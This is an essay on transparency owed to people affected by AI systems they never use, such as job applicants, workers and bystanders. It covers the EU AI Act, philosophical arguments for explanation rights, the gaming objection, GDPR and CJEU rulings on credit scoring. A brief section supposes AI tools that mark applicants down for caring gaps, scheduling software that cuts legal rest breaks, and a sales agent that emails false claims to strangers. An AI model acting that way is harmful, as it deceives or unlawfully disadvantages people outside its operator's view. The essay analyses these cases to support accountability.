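# Transparency owed to people affected by an AI system who never use it

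## Who is affected by an AI system without using it, and who is told what?

Organisations use AI systems to judge people, manage them at work, watch public places and write to strangers. Most of the people subject to these systems did not choose them and never see their output. An affected person is anyone on whom an AI system's output or action has an effect, whether or not they use the system. Transparency, in AI policy, covers the information that somebody gives out about a system, including that it exists, what it is for, how well it works and why it produced a particular result. Much of this information goes to regulators and the organisations that buy AI, and rather less goes to affected people such as job applicants, warehouse workers and passers-by.

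### From the vendor to the applicant

Take an invented case. A software company sells a tool that reads job applications and gives each one a score from 0 to 5. A supermarket chain buys it. Four hundred people apply for one vacancy, and a recruiter opens a list with the highest scores at the top. She reads down until she has ten people to interview. One applicant, who scored 2.1, gets an email thanking him for his interest. (In the United States, job applicants have sued the hiring-software company Eightfold over a similar tool.)

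The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops and supplies the system. The supermarket chain is the deployer, or operator, the organisation that puts it to use. The recruiter, who works with the tool directly, is the user. The applicant has none of these roles. "Provider" and "deployer" are terms from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose main duties concern "high-risk" systems, including hiring tools. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu with the 2026 amendments, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". Under these definitions, the recruiter is legally part of the supermarket chain and has no separate role.

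The provider knows most. It has the training data, the test results and the technical documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems. This documentation is for the authorities, who in certain cases can also obtain the data sets and source code, according to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of an EU-hosted training course on AI and data protection. The supermarket gets the less detailed instructions for use, whose purpose under Article 3 is "to inform the deployer". In the invented case, they might state that the provider designed the tool for shop-floor jobs and tested it on applications in English, and that differences of less than half a point mean little. The recruiter may never open these instructions. Her screen shows a name, a number and perhaps a few highlighted phrases. The applicant has the email, which does not mention the tool.

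Some of this loss is deliberate, but *Transparency towards Stakeholders* points out that an organisation also cannot disclose information it does not have. If the applicant writes back to ask why he failed, a well-meaning recruiter can give him the number and the phrases, but she cannot tell him how the tool weighed them unless the software company told the supermarket. The software company may not know either, because it built its tool on another firm's language model. Separate rules in the Act cover what the model's supplier must disclose, but they too direct the information to other businesses, requiring the supplier to tell companies that build on the model about its architecture and the type of data used to train it, among other things.

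### Decision subjects, workers and bystanders

The applicant is a decision subject, an affected person about whom somebody makes a decision with the system's help. Borrowers, benefit claimants and defendants asking for bail are also decision subjects. A job applicant at least knows a decision is coming, because he asked for it, though he may not know that software has a part in it. His relationship with the supermarket is short, and he began it. He can withdraw, but he then gives up the job, and withdrawing helps him little if the other supermarkets bought the same tool.

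Workers managed by AI have a longer relationship with the system. If software sets the shifts of a supermarket's cashiers and ranks their speed at the till, a cashier will probably notice, since it affects her every day, but she may not know what it measures. She has a contract, a manager to ask and perhaps a union, but she can't leave the system without leaving her job. Workers sometimes also take part in the system's operation. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Uber's Real Time ID, which checks drivers' identities by facial recognition, and records it as having harmed certain demographic groups. Drivers have to present their faces for the check, and the company acts on the result.

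A bystander is someone affected by an AI system without being the subject of a formal decision, such as a passer-by filmed by the shop's camera or a stranger who gets an email from an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself over many steps). Bystanders have no relationship with the operator and may never learn that the system exists, so they have little opportunity to avoid it. A passer-by would have to see a sign about the camera before having a reason to take another street, and there may be no other street to take.

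The same system can affect people in different ways. Golpayegani and colleagues also describe an imaginary exam-monitoring tool that analyses a student's webcam video and alerts an instructor if the student looks away, leaves the room or is joined by someone else. The student is a decision subject, while a flatmate who walks in is a bystander whom nobody would have had occasion to warn.

For cases that fit none of the groups neatly, the questions in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) are more useful than a label. The paper presents a design for software that helps deployers assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. The questions are whether the person's part in the system is active or passive, intended or unintended, and informed or uninformed, and whether the person can check or change the output. The paper's example is a traveller at an automated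 passport gate, who walks up to the gate on purpose and can see it. The flatmate's part is passive, unintended and uninformed.

### Four forms of disclosure

| Form | Content | Written for | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that somebody uses, or used, an AI system | The affected person | A line in the job advertisement |
| Explanation | An account of how a particular output or decision came about | The decision subject, often on request | Why this application scored 2.1 |
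| Documentation | A description of the system, its tests and its limits | Deployers, developers who build on the system, authorities | The instructions for use and the technical file |
| Public register | A public list of systems | Anyone who looks | An entry with the tool's name and purpose |

Notice, explanations, documentation and registers do not substitute for one another. An applicant who has had no notice that a tool was used will not think to ask for an explanation. He cannot tell from an explanation of his own score of 2.1 whether the tool gives people like him low scores in general. He would need test results for that, which are in the documentation. Some documentation is public, such as the model cards in which developers describe a model's uses, tests and limits, but it is mostly read by other developers and customers. He might find the tool by name in a register, but the entry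 would not show whether the tool had scored him.

The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of the intergovernmental organisation's AI principles, makes some of the same distinctions. Under it, organisations should make people aware of "their interactions with AI systems, including in the workplace". They should also give those affected enough plain information to understand an output, and give those "adversely affected" enough to challenge it. The wording on interactions fits a chatbot better than a hiring tool, since the applicant never interacts with the tool. But the accompanying rationale covers the applicant too, because it calls for disclosure when AI has a part in a prediction, recommendation or decision.

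Under the OECD text, an organisation's duty to help people understand an output applies only "where feasible and useful". The duty to help them challenge it has no such qualifier, although the rationale includes the phrase "to the extent practicable". The principle does not in general cover source code or proprietary data sets, because they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome and may be trade secrets. The OECD also warns that requiring explainability can burden small firms most, and that it can reduce accuracy because developers may have to limit a model to a few variables that humans can follow.

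Some disclosures are for one person and others are for a population. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), a study of explanation methods under the AI Act, finds that the deployer's duties under Article 26 concern specific individuals while the system is running, and that those under Article 27 concern affected people in general before launch. An explanation is for a single applicant, while an impact assessment or a register entry has to serve every applicant, including those who never ask for an explanation.

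### What official texts call these people

Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, applies the Act to "affected persons that are located in the Union". Article 3 has about seventy definitions but does not define "affected person". It uses the phrase once, in the definition of AI literacy, which lists affected persons among those who need the skills "to make an informed deployment of AI systems", even though they don't deploy any. The Act does define the roles of businesses. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six precisely defined categories of actor, which the Act groups together as "operators". The Act's use of this term is much broader than the everyday one and includes importers and distributors.

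The gap is an old one. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) noted it in the draft and proposed to count a person as affected if they are subject to the system's adverse effects. That reading has a drawback where information is concerned. The applicant who scored 2.1 does not know whether the tool harmed him or ranked him fairly, and he would need some information to find out. If only the harmed are "affected", he has to establish the harm before he can claim the means of discovering it. Digital-rights groups wanted the deployer to settle the matter in advance. In EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a set of proposals from European Digital Rights and its partners, deployers would have had to define the categories of people likely to be affected before they switched a high-risk system on. (The draft called deployers "users" at the time, which makes the older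 literature easy to misread.)

International standards use the term "AI subject". ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the basic glossary of the two main standards bodies, lists it as a stakeholder role alongside the provider, producer, customer, partner and authorities. Golpayegani and colleagues, who turned the Act and the standards into a machine-readable vocabulary, define an AI subject as an entity "subject to or impacted by the use of AI", whereas an AI user interacts with the system. Their definition of an AI subject is close to "affected person" and does not depend on harm. An expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses "affected stakeholders" for those whom AI affects "indirectly". "Indirectly" describes the flatmate's situation better than that of a man whose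 application the tool has marked down.

A later ISO/IEC guide, which India issued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance for AI Applications* (2024), covers people further removed from the system. Its "community" consists of people who neither make nor use an application but still feel its effects, such as family, neighbours and colleagues. In one worked example, about software that looks for defects in wind-turbine blades, the community includes the people who live near the turbines. Customers are often consulted from the first planning stage, but the community becomes involved only at deployment. The guide gives the community questions to ask about what data the operator collects, who measures the impact and how often, and what recourse people have. It also makes the organisation that plans to develop or use the AI responsible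 for identifying and engaging with the people the technology may affect, including community members.

The most detailed scheme comes from a research paper, *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which distinguishes six roles. It argues that one cannot call a system interpretable without saying who is to interpret it. In the hiring case, the software company is the creator, and the recruiter is the "operator", which in this scheme means the person who uses the system directly. The managers who decided how the supermarket would use the scores are the executors, and the applicant is the decision-subject. Earlier applicants whose files were used in training are data-subjects, and anyone who audits the tool is an examiner.

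The information a decision-subject needs depends on whether they are simply curious about the result, want to change it, or want to challenge it. Tomsett and colleagues give the examples of a loan applicant who asks what to do differently to get a better risk score and a defendant who suspects discrimination. The applicant can use a counterfactual explanation, which gives the change in a person's data that would have changed the result. The defendant wants to contest the decision as wrong, and advice on how to score better next time doesn't help with that.

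If a camera films a passer-by and nobody makes a decision about them, the scheme gives that person no role unless the footage is used for training. A stranger who receives an email from an AI agent has a role only if the agent counts as an executor. The scheme does allow for the possibility that machines might fill some of the roles.

### Two kinds of misaligned behaviour

A system's behaviour is misaligned if it departs from what the provider or operator claims for the system, or from the norms that bind those who run it. An unfavourable result for the applicant is not in itself misaligned. A low score may be correct if the job requires a forklift licence and he has none.

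Suppose, though, that the tool cannot read applications laid out in two columns and skips the work history, so good candidates get a 1. The tool is then failing its operator, the supermarket, which paid to find good candidates. The recruiter may take a while to notice, because she reads from the top of the list and the misread applications are at the bottom. But nobody in the chain gains from leaving the fault alone, so once she notices, she will complain, and the software company will have a reason to fix it because it wants to keep its customer.

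Now suppose that the tool reads every application correctly and has learned from the supermarket's records that people with gaps in their work history tend to quit sooner, so it marks them down. Many of the gaps come from illness or from caring for children. Staff turnover falls and the recruiter is pleased. The tool does what its operator wants but harms applicants. If equality law forbids this effect, the behaviour is misaligned, because the law binds the supermarket. The tool might even test well, because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider sets.

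In this second case the operator has no reason to report anything and little reason to look. The supermarket holds the scores that would reveal the pattern, while the applicants, who would gain from seeing it, have only one email each. Workers and bystanders can be in the same position. For example, scheduling software may save money by cutting rest breaks below the legal minimum, and a sales agent may win customers by emailing false claims to strangers.

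Tomsett and colleagues observed that the goals of decision-subjects can clash with those of the people who build and run a system. The lender in their example fears that an applicant who understands the scoring will game it. This fear can be reasonable, since a student who knows how cheating-detection software works may well find a way around it. But an operator whose system does something unlawful can give the same reason for refusing to explain it, and the applicant cannot tell from the refusal which kind of operator he is dealing with.

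According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, the AI Act relies on the provider and the deployer to look after the perspectives of affected parties. That is fairly safe for the two-column fault, but in the case of the gaps in work history, these are the organisations that benefit. An outside authority could step in, but in the advertising and navigation examples of Tomsett and colleagues, the data-protection authority usually examines a system only after a complaint or a request for information. Here the complaint would have to come from people who do not know that the supermarket uses a scoring tool.

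## Why would information be owed to people who are not users?

The supermarket is the software company's customer, so it can bargain for information about the scoring tool. The applicant who scored 2.1 didn't pay or sign a contract with either company, so if either owes him information, the duty must rest on something other than a sale. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several grounds for such a duty, mostly with decision subjects in mind, and not all of them apply to bystanders.

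### People who cannot leave

One reason is that customers who distrust a product can stop using it, while people affected by an AI system often can't avoid it. A provider that fears losing customers has a reason to treat them well, even if they know little about how the product works. But a job applicant screened by an AI tool can avoid it only by giving up the job. People in her position have to complain, negotiate or sue, and they can't do any of these about a system they have never heard of. They therefore have a stronger claim to information than customers do.

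This argument applies to some people in all three groups, but it does not separate users from non-users. The recruiter is a user and cannot drop the tool, because her employer chose it. A stranger who gets an email from an AI agent can block the address. The argument depends on whether a person can leave without undue hardship. It also does not settle how much to disclose. It supports notice most directly, and the case for disclosing more depends on what the person could do with the information.

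### Speaking up for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) makes the lack of an exit part of a broader argument for a right to explanations. For her, a right limits what decision makers may do at their own discretion. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only a tolerable burden. Vredenburgh bases the right to explanations on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, adapting one's conduct to them and correcting mistakes afterwards. This interest is weighty in hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, or that provide goods they can hardly do without. Opaque algorithms threaten it, as opaque bureaucracies always have. Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations because these are necessary to protect the interest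 and not too burdensome to provide.

Someone turned down for a job over her credit score needs to know the employer's rule and the reason for it to contest the decision. Without an explanation, she may not know that the employer reads the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. Evidence of wrongdoing could be enough in some cases, such as one Vredenburgh discusses. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission without needing an explanation, but most applicants have no lawyer in the family.

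Vredenburgh has fairly general explanations in mind. The Australian government used an algorithm that spread welfare claimants' yearly income evenly over the year, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, claimants could correct the mistakes without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own files. Vredenburgh would also give people free access to experts, like caseworkers or union representatives, who could explain the rules and spot patterns across many cases.

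This gives the rejected applicant less than one might expect. Vredenburgh considers rejection by one employer less serious than a refusal of credit. For hiring, she points to US discrimination law, which requires an employer to justify its method once there is evidence of a troubling statistical pattern. But applicants will not see a pattern unless a free expert collects their results. The right is better suited to workers, such as drivers whom a platform removes automatically when their ratings fall. It offers very little to a passer-by filmed by a shop's camera, who has no decision to correct or rule to satisfy but may want a say in whether the shop can film the street.

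Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right. An explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is true and somebody can check it independently. They argue that these demands conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the criteria emerge along the way. A supermarket can state in advance that a job requires a forklift licence, but an interviewer may recognise a good store manager without being able to say how, and would choose worse if she could use only grounds an outsider could verify. Cordasco and Véliz accept that organisations sometimes owe full explanations, but for reasons of legality, fairness and trust rather than self-advocacy.

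In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge also base that right on trust. They reject the view of informed consent as a single, finished transaction, which works badly when a company puts people's data to new uses. Their argument fits applicants and employees, who handed over their data. It is harder to apply to the flatmate who walked into view of the exam software, because he never consented to anything.

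### Consideration and legitimate power

An applicant may be owed more than an explanation of the result. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision makers owe due consideration to the people they judge, and that opaque systems can violate this duty. An explanation does not guarantee due consideration. The supermarket could truthfully tell an applicant that the tool lowered his score because of a gap in his work history, even though nobody had asked whether the gap was relevant to how he would do the job. The duty supports disclosure indirectly, because the recruiter must know what a score is based on to weigh it properly, and the applicant later needs information to check that he got due consideration. The argument covers applicants, and workers when a manager decides something about them, but not bystanders.

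The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power over others is legitimate only if the members of a political community can establish that its holders use it properly. They cannot do so if the holders are unable to explain the systems behind their decisions, so the holders owe the community an explanation. The summary in MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* calls this a "publicity requirement" on governing power. It covers bystanders too, so a resident can ask how the police choose streets for their cameras even if no camera ever films her. But the requirement applies only to governing power, which a tax office has and a large online platform arguably has. A supermarket with one vacancy does not have it, although a software company that screens applicants for most shops in a region comes closer.

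If the public is the audience, personal explanations may be the wrong thing to provide. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk imagines child-protection software that lists what parents must change to keep their child. They might have to move house or start treatment, and with so much at stake they would obey without being able to question the advice. The explanation would give them more power to get what they want, but it would also give the state more power over them. Pamuk proposes that governments justify the whole system to the public, in plain language and by standards that people have settled politically. Her opening example is a US State Department policy of March 2025, under which an AI tool reviewed foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Reported visa revocations reached 1,400 in the first month and a half. A list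 of forbidden phrases might have helped a student keep a visa, but the public could not have used it to judge whether the policy was defensible.

### Doubts about a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider explanations of single bureaucratic decisions, explanations required by public reason (the idea that citizens must be able to accept the grounds on which others rule them) and explanations of entire systems. They find each superfluous, impossible to obtain or inferior to some other means. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable science-based policy. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered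 to support a right.

Some supporters of explanation rights share part of this doubt. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) supports keeping these rights but warns that they burden individuals and can give them an illusion of remedy. It calls for more attention to impact assessments and to agencies that act on people's behalf.

These objections weaken the case for personal explanations more than the case for disclosure in general. Only results for whole groups would expose the tool that marks people down for gaps in their work history. An audit could supply those results, but someone would have to conduct it and publish the findings. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which experts establish that a model is reliable, and decision subjects and the public are entitled to assurance that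 the experts have done so.

Personal explanations also cost money. Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, describe a consensus that people have a moral right to an explanation of high-stakes automated decisions, and ask how anyone can afford to provide it. "Consensus" is too strong, given Karlan and Kugelberg's paper. The cost depends on the type of disclosure. Four hundred personal explanations take a lot of work, but one description of the rules serves every applicant, and Vredenburgh mainly asks for that. She concedes that a simple description of a very complex model may be somewhat inaccurate. She would forbid an opaque system that imposes serious harms if people cannot learn how to comply with its rules, but she would accept a rougher description of a system that distributes benefits.

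### Neighbours of a chemical plant

Environmental law offers a reason to inform people even when no one has made a decision about them. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Two years later, the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory. Industrial facilities above certain thresholds must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The EU's Seveso rules are named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. The current directive, from 2012, requires that people likely to be affected by a major accident at one of the most dangerous sites regularly receive clear safety information without having to ask for it.

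The reasoning behind these laws is that the operator creates a risk for its own benefit, and the neighbours bear it without having agreed to it and usually without being able to see it. Information would help them protect themselves or press for changes, and the operator can supply it more easily than they can find it, so the operator owes it to them. This applies even if the neighbours don't buy from the plant or work there, and even if nobody makes a decision about them. An argument of this form therefore covers bystanders as well as applicants and workers.

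Disclosure rules for industrial hazards carry over best to AI systems that stay in one place. A sign at the edge of the area a facial recognition camera covers serves roughly the same purpose as the safety leaflets given to people near hazardous plants under the EU's Seveso Directive. The US Toxics Release Inventory is also a good precedent for publishing totals. A resident cannot tell from the tonnage a plant releases whether it caused her cough, but she or a journalist can compare the plant with others. Error rates for hiring tools would allow the same kind of comparison.

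Unlike a chemical plant, a hiring tool has no surrounding neighbourhood, so its operator does not know whom it will affect until they apply. Chemical releases can also be measured by weight, but there is no common unit for a wrongful rejection, a false email and a missed rest break. A resident who hears a siren can close her windows, while an applicant who knows about the tool can do little except rewrite his application. Disclosure can also make a scoring tool worse, because applicants learn what it rewards, whereas telling neighbours about benzene does not make it more toxic.

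### When disclosure makes decisions worse

Decision makers often say they keep their methods secret to prevent gaming. Two law professors, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine when this is a good reason. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person it is about, and true if it is correct from society's point of view. (Other writers use "positive" differently, for instance to describe a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.) Suppose the supermarket's tool sorts applications into a pile for the recruiter to read and a pile to reject.

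| | The recruiter reads the application | The tool rejects the application |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant suits the job | True positive | False negative |
| Applicant does not suit the job | False positive | True negative |

Gaming makes decisions worse because it turns a true negative into a false positive, as when an unsuitable applicant invents experience and gets through. But applicants can also respond to disclosure in ways that don't make decisions worse. A good applicant may learn that the tool cannot read two-column layouts and reformat the application, which turns a false negative into a true positive. An unsuitable applicant may take a forklift course and become suitable.

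Some invented numbers show how the balance can tip. Of the 400 applicants, 100 suit the job. The tool passes 80 of them along with 30 unsuitable applicants, which makes 50 mistakes. The supermarket then publishes the criteria, and a similar group applies for the next vacancy. Of the 20 good applicants whom the tool would have missed, 15 now get through, but so do 40 more unsuitable ones. The tool makes 75 mistakes, and disclosure has done harm. Now take a worse tool that misses 60 of the good applicants. If three-quarters of those get through after publication, again with 40 more unsuitable ones, the number of mistakes falls from 90 to 85. (The sums treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is itself a judgement.)

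According to Cofone and Strandburg, a disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold: the criterion is a loose stand-in for what the decision maker wants to know, the disclosure concerns something people can change, the change is worth making for them, and it raises their score without making them more suitable. They give the example of a charity that wants committed staff. Hardly anyone would fake five years of volunteering for ten hours a week. Anyone could volunteer for ten hours once, but that was already a poor criterion. Accurate tools are therefore usually hard to game, and gaming matters little when a tool is very inaccurate.

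Disclosure sometimes lets people game a tool. For example, visits to a gang's hideout identify its members well only until they learn that the police are watching it. Tools of middling accuracy are the hardest case, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy is sometimes the best policy for these tools. Even then, an applicant cannot game a tool's training data or error rates, so the risk of gaming is no reason to withhold them.

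### Why an operator may prefer secrecy anyway

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but knows more and has its own interests. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the decision maker as the agent. This is easy to accept for a welfare office, but they also apply it to private employers, lenders and landlords, arguing that discrimination law and similar rules make these firms responsible for public aims. A supermarket, for example, hires for its own purposes but must follow those rules when it does.

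With 400 applicants, the supermarket wastes an interview when the tool passes an unsuitable applicant (a false positive), but loses almost nothing when it rejects a good one (a false negative), because plenty of other good applicants remain. The rejected applicant bears that loss, so the supermarket has little reason to pay for a tool with fewer false negatives. Publishing the figures might expose it to complaints, lawsuits and the price of a better tool, while applicants would get most of the benefit. The supermarket can therefore prefer secrecy even when disclosure would improve the decisions, and it is more likely to cite the risk of applicants gaming the tool than to give these reasons.

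Bystanders can also lose out. PredPol is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Cofone and Strandburg cite false-alarm rates for it of 99.4 to 99.9 per cent, depending on the type of crime. Police departments complain when such software misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say.

Cofone and Strandburg's remedy begins with the "error profile", the rates of false positives and false negatives for each group of people. A tool that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases overall can be wrong in 3 per cent for one group and 35 per cent for another, if the second group makes up about a fifth of the applicants. They would have operators routinely publish these figures, together with the share of each group that gets a favourable decision. An operator with no figures would fail the minimum standard, and one with bad figures would have to justify them or disclose more, if necessary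 only to an auditor, a regulator or a court.

The supermarket never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job, so it cannot directly count its false negatives. It could review a sample of applications more thoroughly. It can also count how many people from each group got through, which doesn't require judging who deserved to. Auditors can also develop interests of their own, and Cofone and Strandburg have no perfect solution to that problem.

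They apply the same test to trade secrets, which European courts must now also weigh against a person's right to information. Secrecy lets a company recover its investment before rivals copy its work. That is a fair reason to protect an accurate commercial tool, a weak one if a public agency has already paid for the development, and no reason to protect a tool that works badly. The US right-to-know law contains a workable compromise. A facility can withhold the exact identity of a chemical as a trade secret, but it has to name the chemical's general class and justify the claim to the Environmental Protection Agency. A software company could similarly keep its code secret and publish its error rates.

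Other people's privacy sets a firmer limit. The applicant could judge his 2.1 better if he saw the other 399 applications, but those applicants have not agreed to show him their health or family history. Group totals mostly avoid this problem. Where a group is so small that its total would identify someone, an auditor can look at the records instead. A shop that wanted to tell each passer-by individually that its camera had filmed them would first have to find out who they were, which would intrude on them more than the filming did. A sign or a register entry is usually better, although a particular person can't learn from either what the camera recorded.

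## What can people judged by an AI system find out under European law?

Three EU laws let people get information about an AI system that judges them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers almost any organisation that handles data about them. A new directive on consumer credit gives borrowers a further right. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, but most of these duties don't start until December 2027. So if the supermarket in the invented hiring case is in the EU, the applicant who scored 2.1 has to start with the GDPR.

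### Notice and access under the GDPR

The GDPR gives "data subjects", the people the data describe, rights against "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use the data. The supermarket is a controller. The software company is usually a "processor", which handles the data on the supermarket's instructions, but it also becomes a controller if it uses the applications for its own purposes. The applicant should send his questions to the supermarket, because a company that is only a processor has no duty to answer them.

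The applicant should get some information without having to ask. Under Article 13, when the supermarket collects his application, it must tell him what it will use his data for. If it makes automated decisions, it must say so, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the consequences he can expect. Article 14 requires the same when the data come from somewhere else, such as a credit agency. This information is usually in a privacy notice linked from the application form.

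Once he has been rejected, he can use the right of access in Article 15 to ask whether the supermarket holds data about him and to get a copy, normally free of charge and within a month. He doesn't have to give a reason or suspect that software played a part. The copy should include his score, since a score attached to a named person is personal data, so he can learn about the tool this way even if he had no other notice of it. If the supermarket made an automated decision, he can also ask for the information about its logic.

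"Automated decision" here has the narrow meaning set by Article 22. The decision must rest "solely on automated processing" and have a legal effect on the person or affect them about as seriously. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards.

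Because of the word "solely", the supermarket can easily answer that the recruiter made the decision and the tool only helped her. If that is true, the applicant can still get his score, but the GDPR does not clearly entitle him to know how the tool produced it.

### When the score is already the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), made this answer harder to give in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied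 information and that its customers made the decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court.

The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU's ruling was meant to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score's logic to OQ. The lender might have owed her an explanation, but lenders generally don't have the details.

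The ruling affects scoring itself as well as access to information. If a score is an automated decision, producing it is forbidden unless an exception in Article 22 applies, whether or not the person objects. The German court doubted that German law supplied a valid exception, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

The applicant could use the same reasoning. The recruiter used her own judgement near the top of the list, reading down until she had ten people to interview, but no human looked at the applications at the bottom, so the score alone decided those. The preamble to the GDPR also lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. But he would have to show how the recruiter used the list, and only the supermarket knows that. If she read all 400 applications and sometimes invited people with low scores, his argument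 would probably fail. The judgment sets no figure for how often a company must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it.

The two cases also differ in who must give the explanation. SCHUFA calculates scores as its own business and is a controller, so OQ could turn to it directly. If the software company only follows the supermarket's instructions, the supermarket must give the explanation and get the details from the software company.

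### The customer with the good score

Fourteen months later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy.

The Austrian data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind CK's score. The firm challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and in October 2019 the court found that this did not let her understand her score. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more, and the Vienna city authorities responsible for enforcing it decided that the firm had done enough. CK went back to court. The second court noticed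 that the information she had received was probably untrue, because it showed her to have very good credit, whereas the real assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

That court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what CK would need:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the firm had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different people get the same value

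The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the account was accurate.

The CJEU, however, held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". This settled an old dispute among scholars over whether Article 15 required anything more than general information, which arose because the GDPR mentions an explanation only in its preamble. The controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation doesn't meet this duty, since neither is short and clear enough to understand. The Court reasoned that people can't express their point of view or contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

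The words "actually applied" are the most useful part of the ruling for someone who suspects that a system is misbehaving. A leaflet on how credit scoring generally works would not be enough, and neither would an account that contradicts the result, as the one CK received did. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court had required only aggregate weights, which give the importance of each factor across all cases. Such weights can mislead. In Górski's example, income makes up half of a model's weighting in general, but one person's result may still be decided by credit history.

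According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could also be appropriate to explain a score by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. CK might learn, for instance, that she would have got the contract with an address in another district. She would then know that her address counted against her and could contest that. But a score usually has many counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to give. If it told CK only that a higher income would have been enough, she would not find out about the address.

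A company can no longer refuse to give an explanation just by citing trade secrecy. If a controller believes that the explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore never see the list of other people's scores, but a judge could use it to check whether the firm's account is true. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that, like Austria's, exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

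This route is slow. The final Austrian ruling dates from October 2019, the CJEU answered in February 2025, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would fight that long over a €10 contract. Authorities can help others benefit from a case like CK's. In March 2025, Austria's data-protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to point out the judgment.

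### A lower threshold for borrowers

People who apply for consumer credit have had a stronger right to an explanation since 20 November 2026, when national laws based on the new Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. Under Article 18, the right applies whenever the assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. A bank can no longer avoid explaining a refusal on the grounds that an employee signed it, and the borrower doesn't have to prove how much that employee relied on the score.

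The lender has to explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also state their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Because the lender must provide the explanation, a bank that buys scores from an agency has to find out enough about them to explain them.

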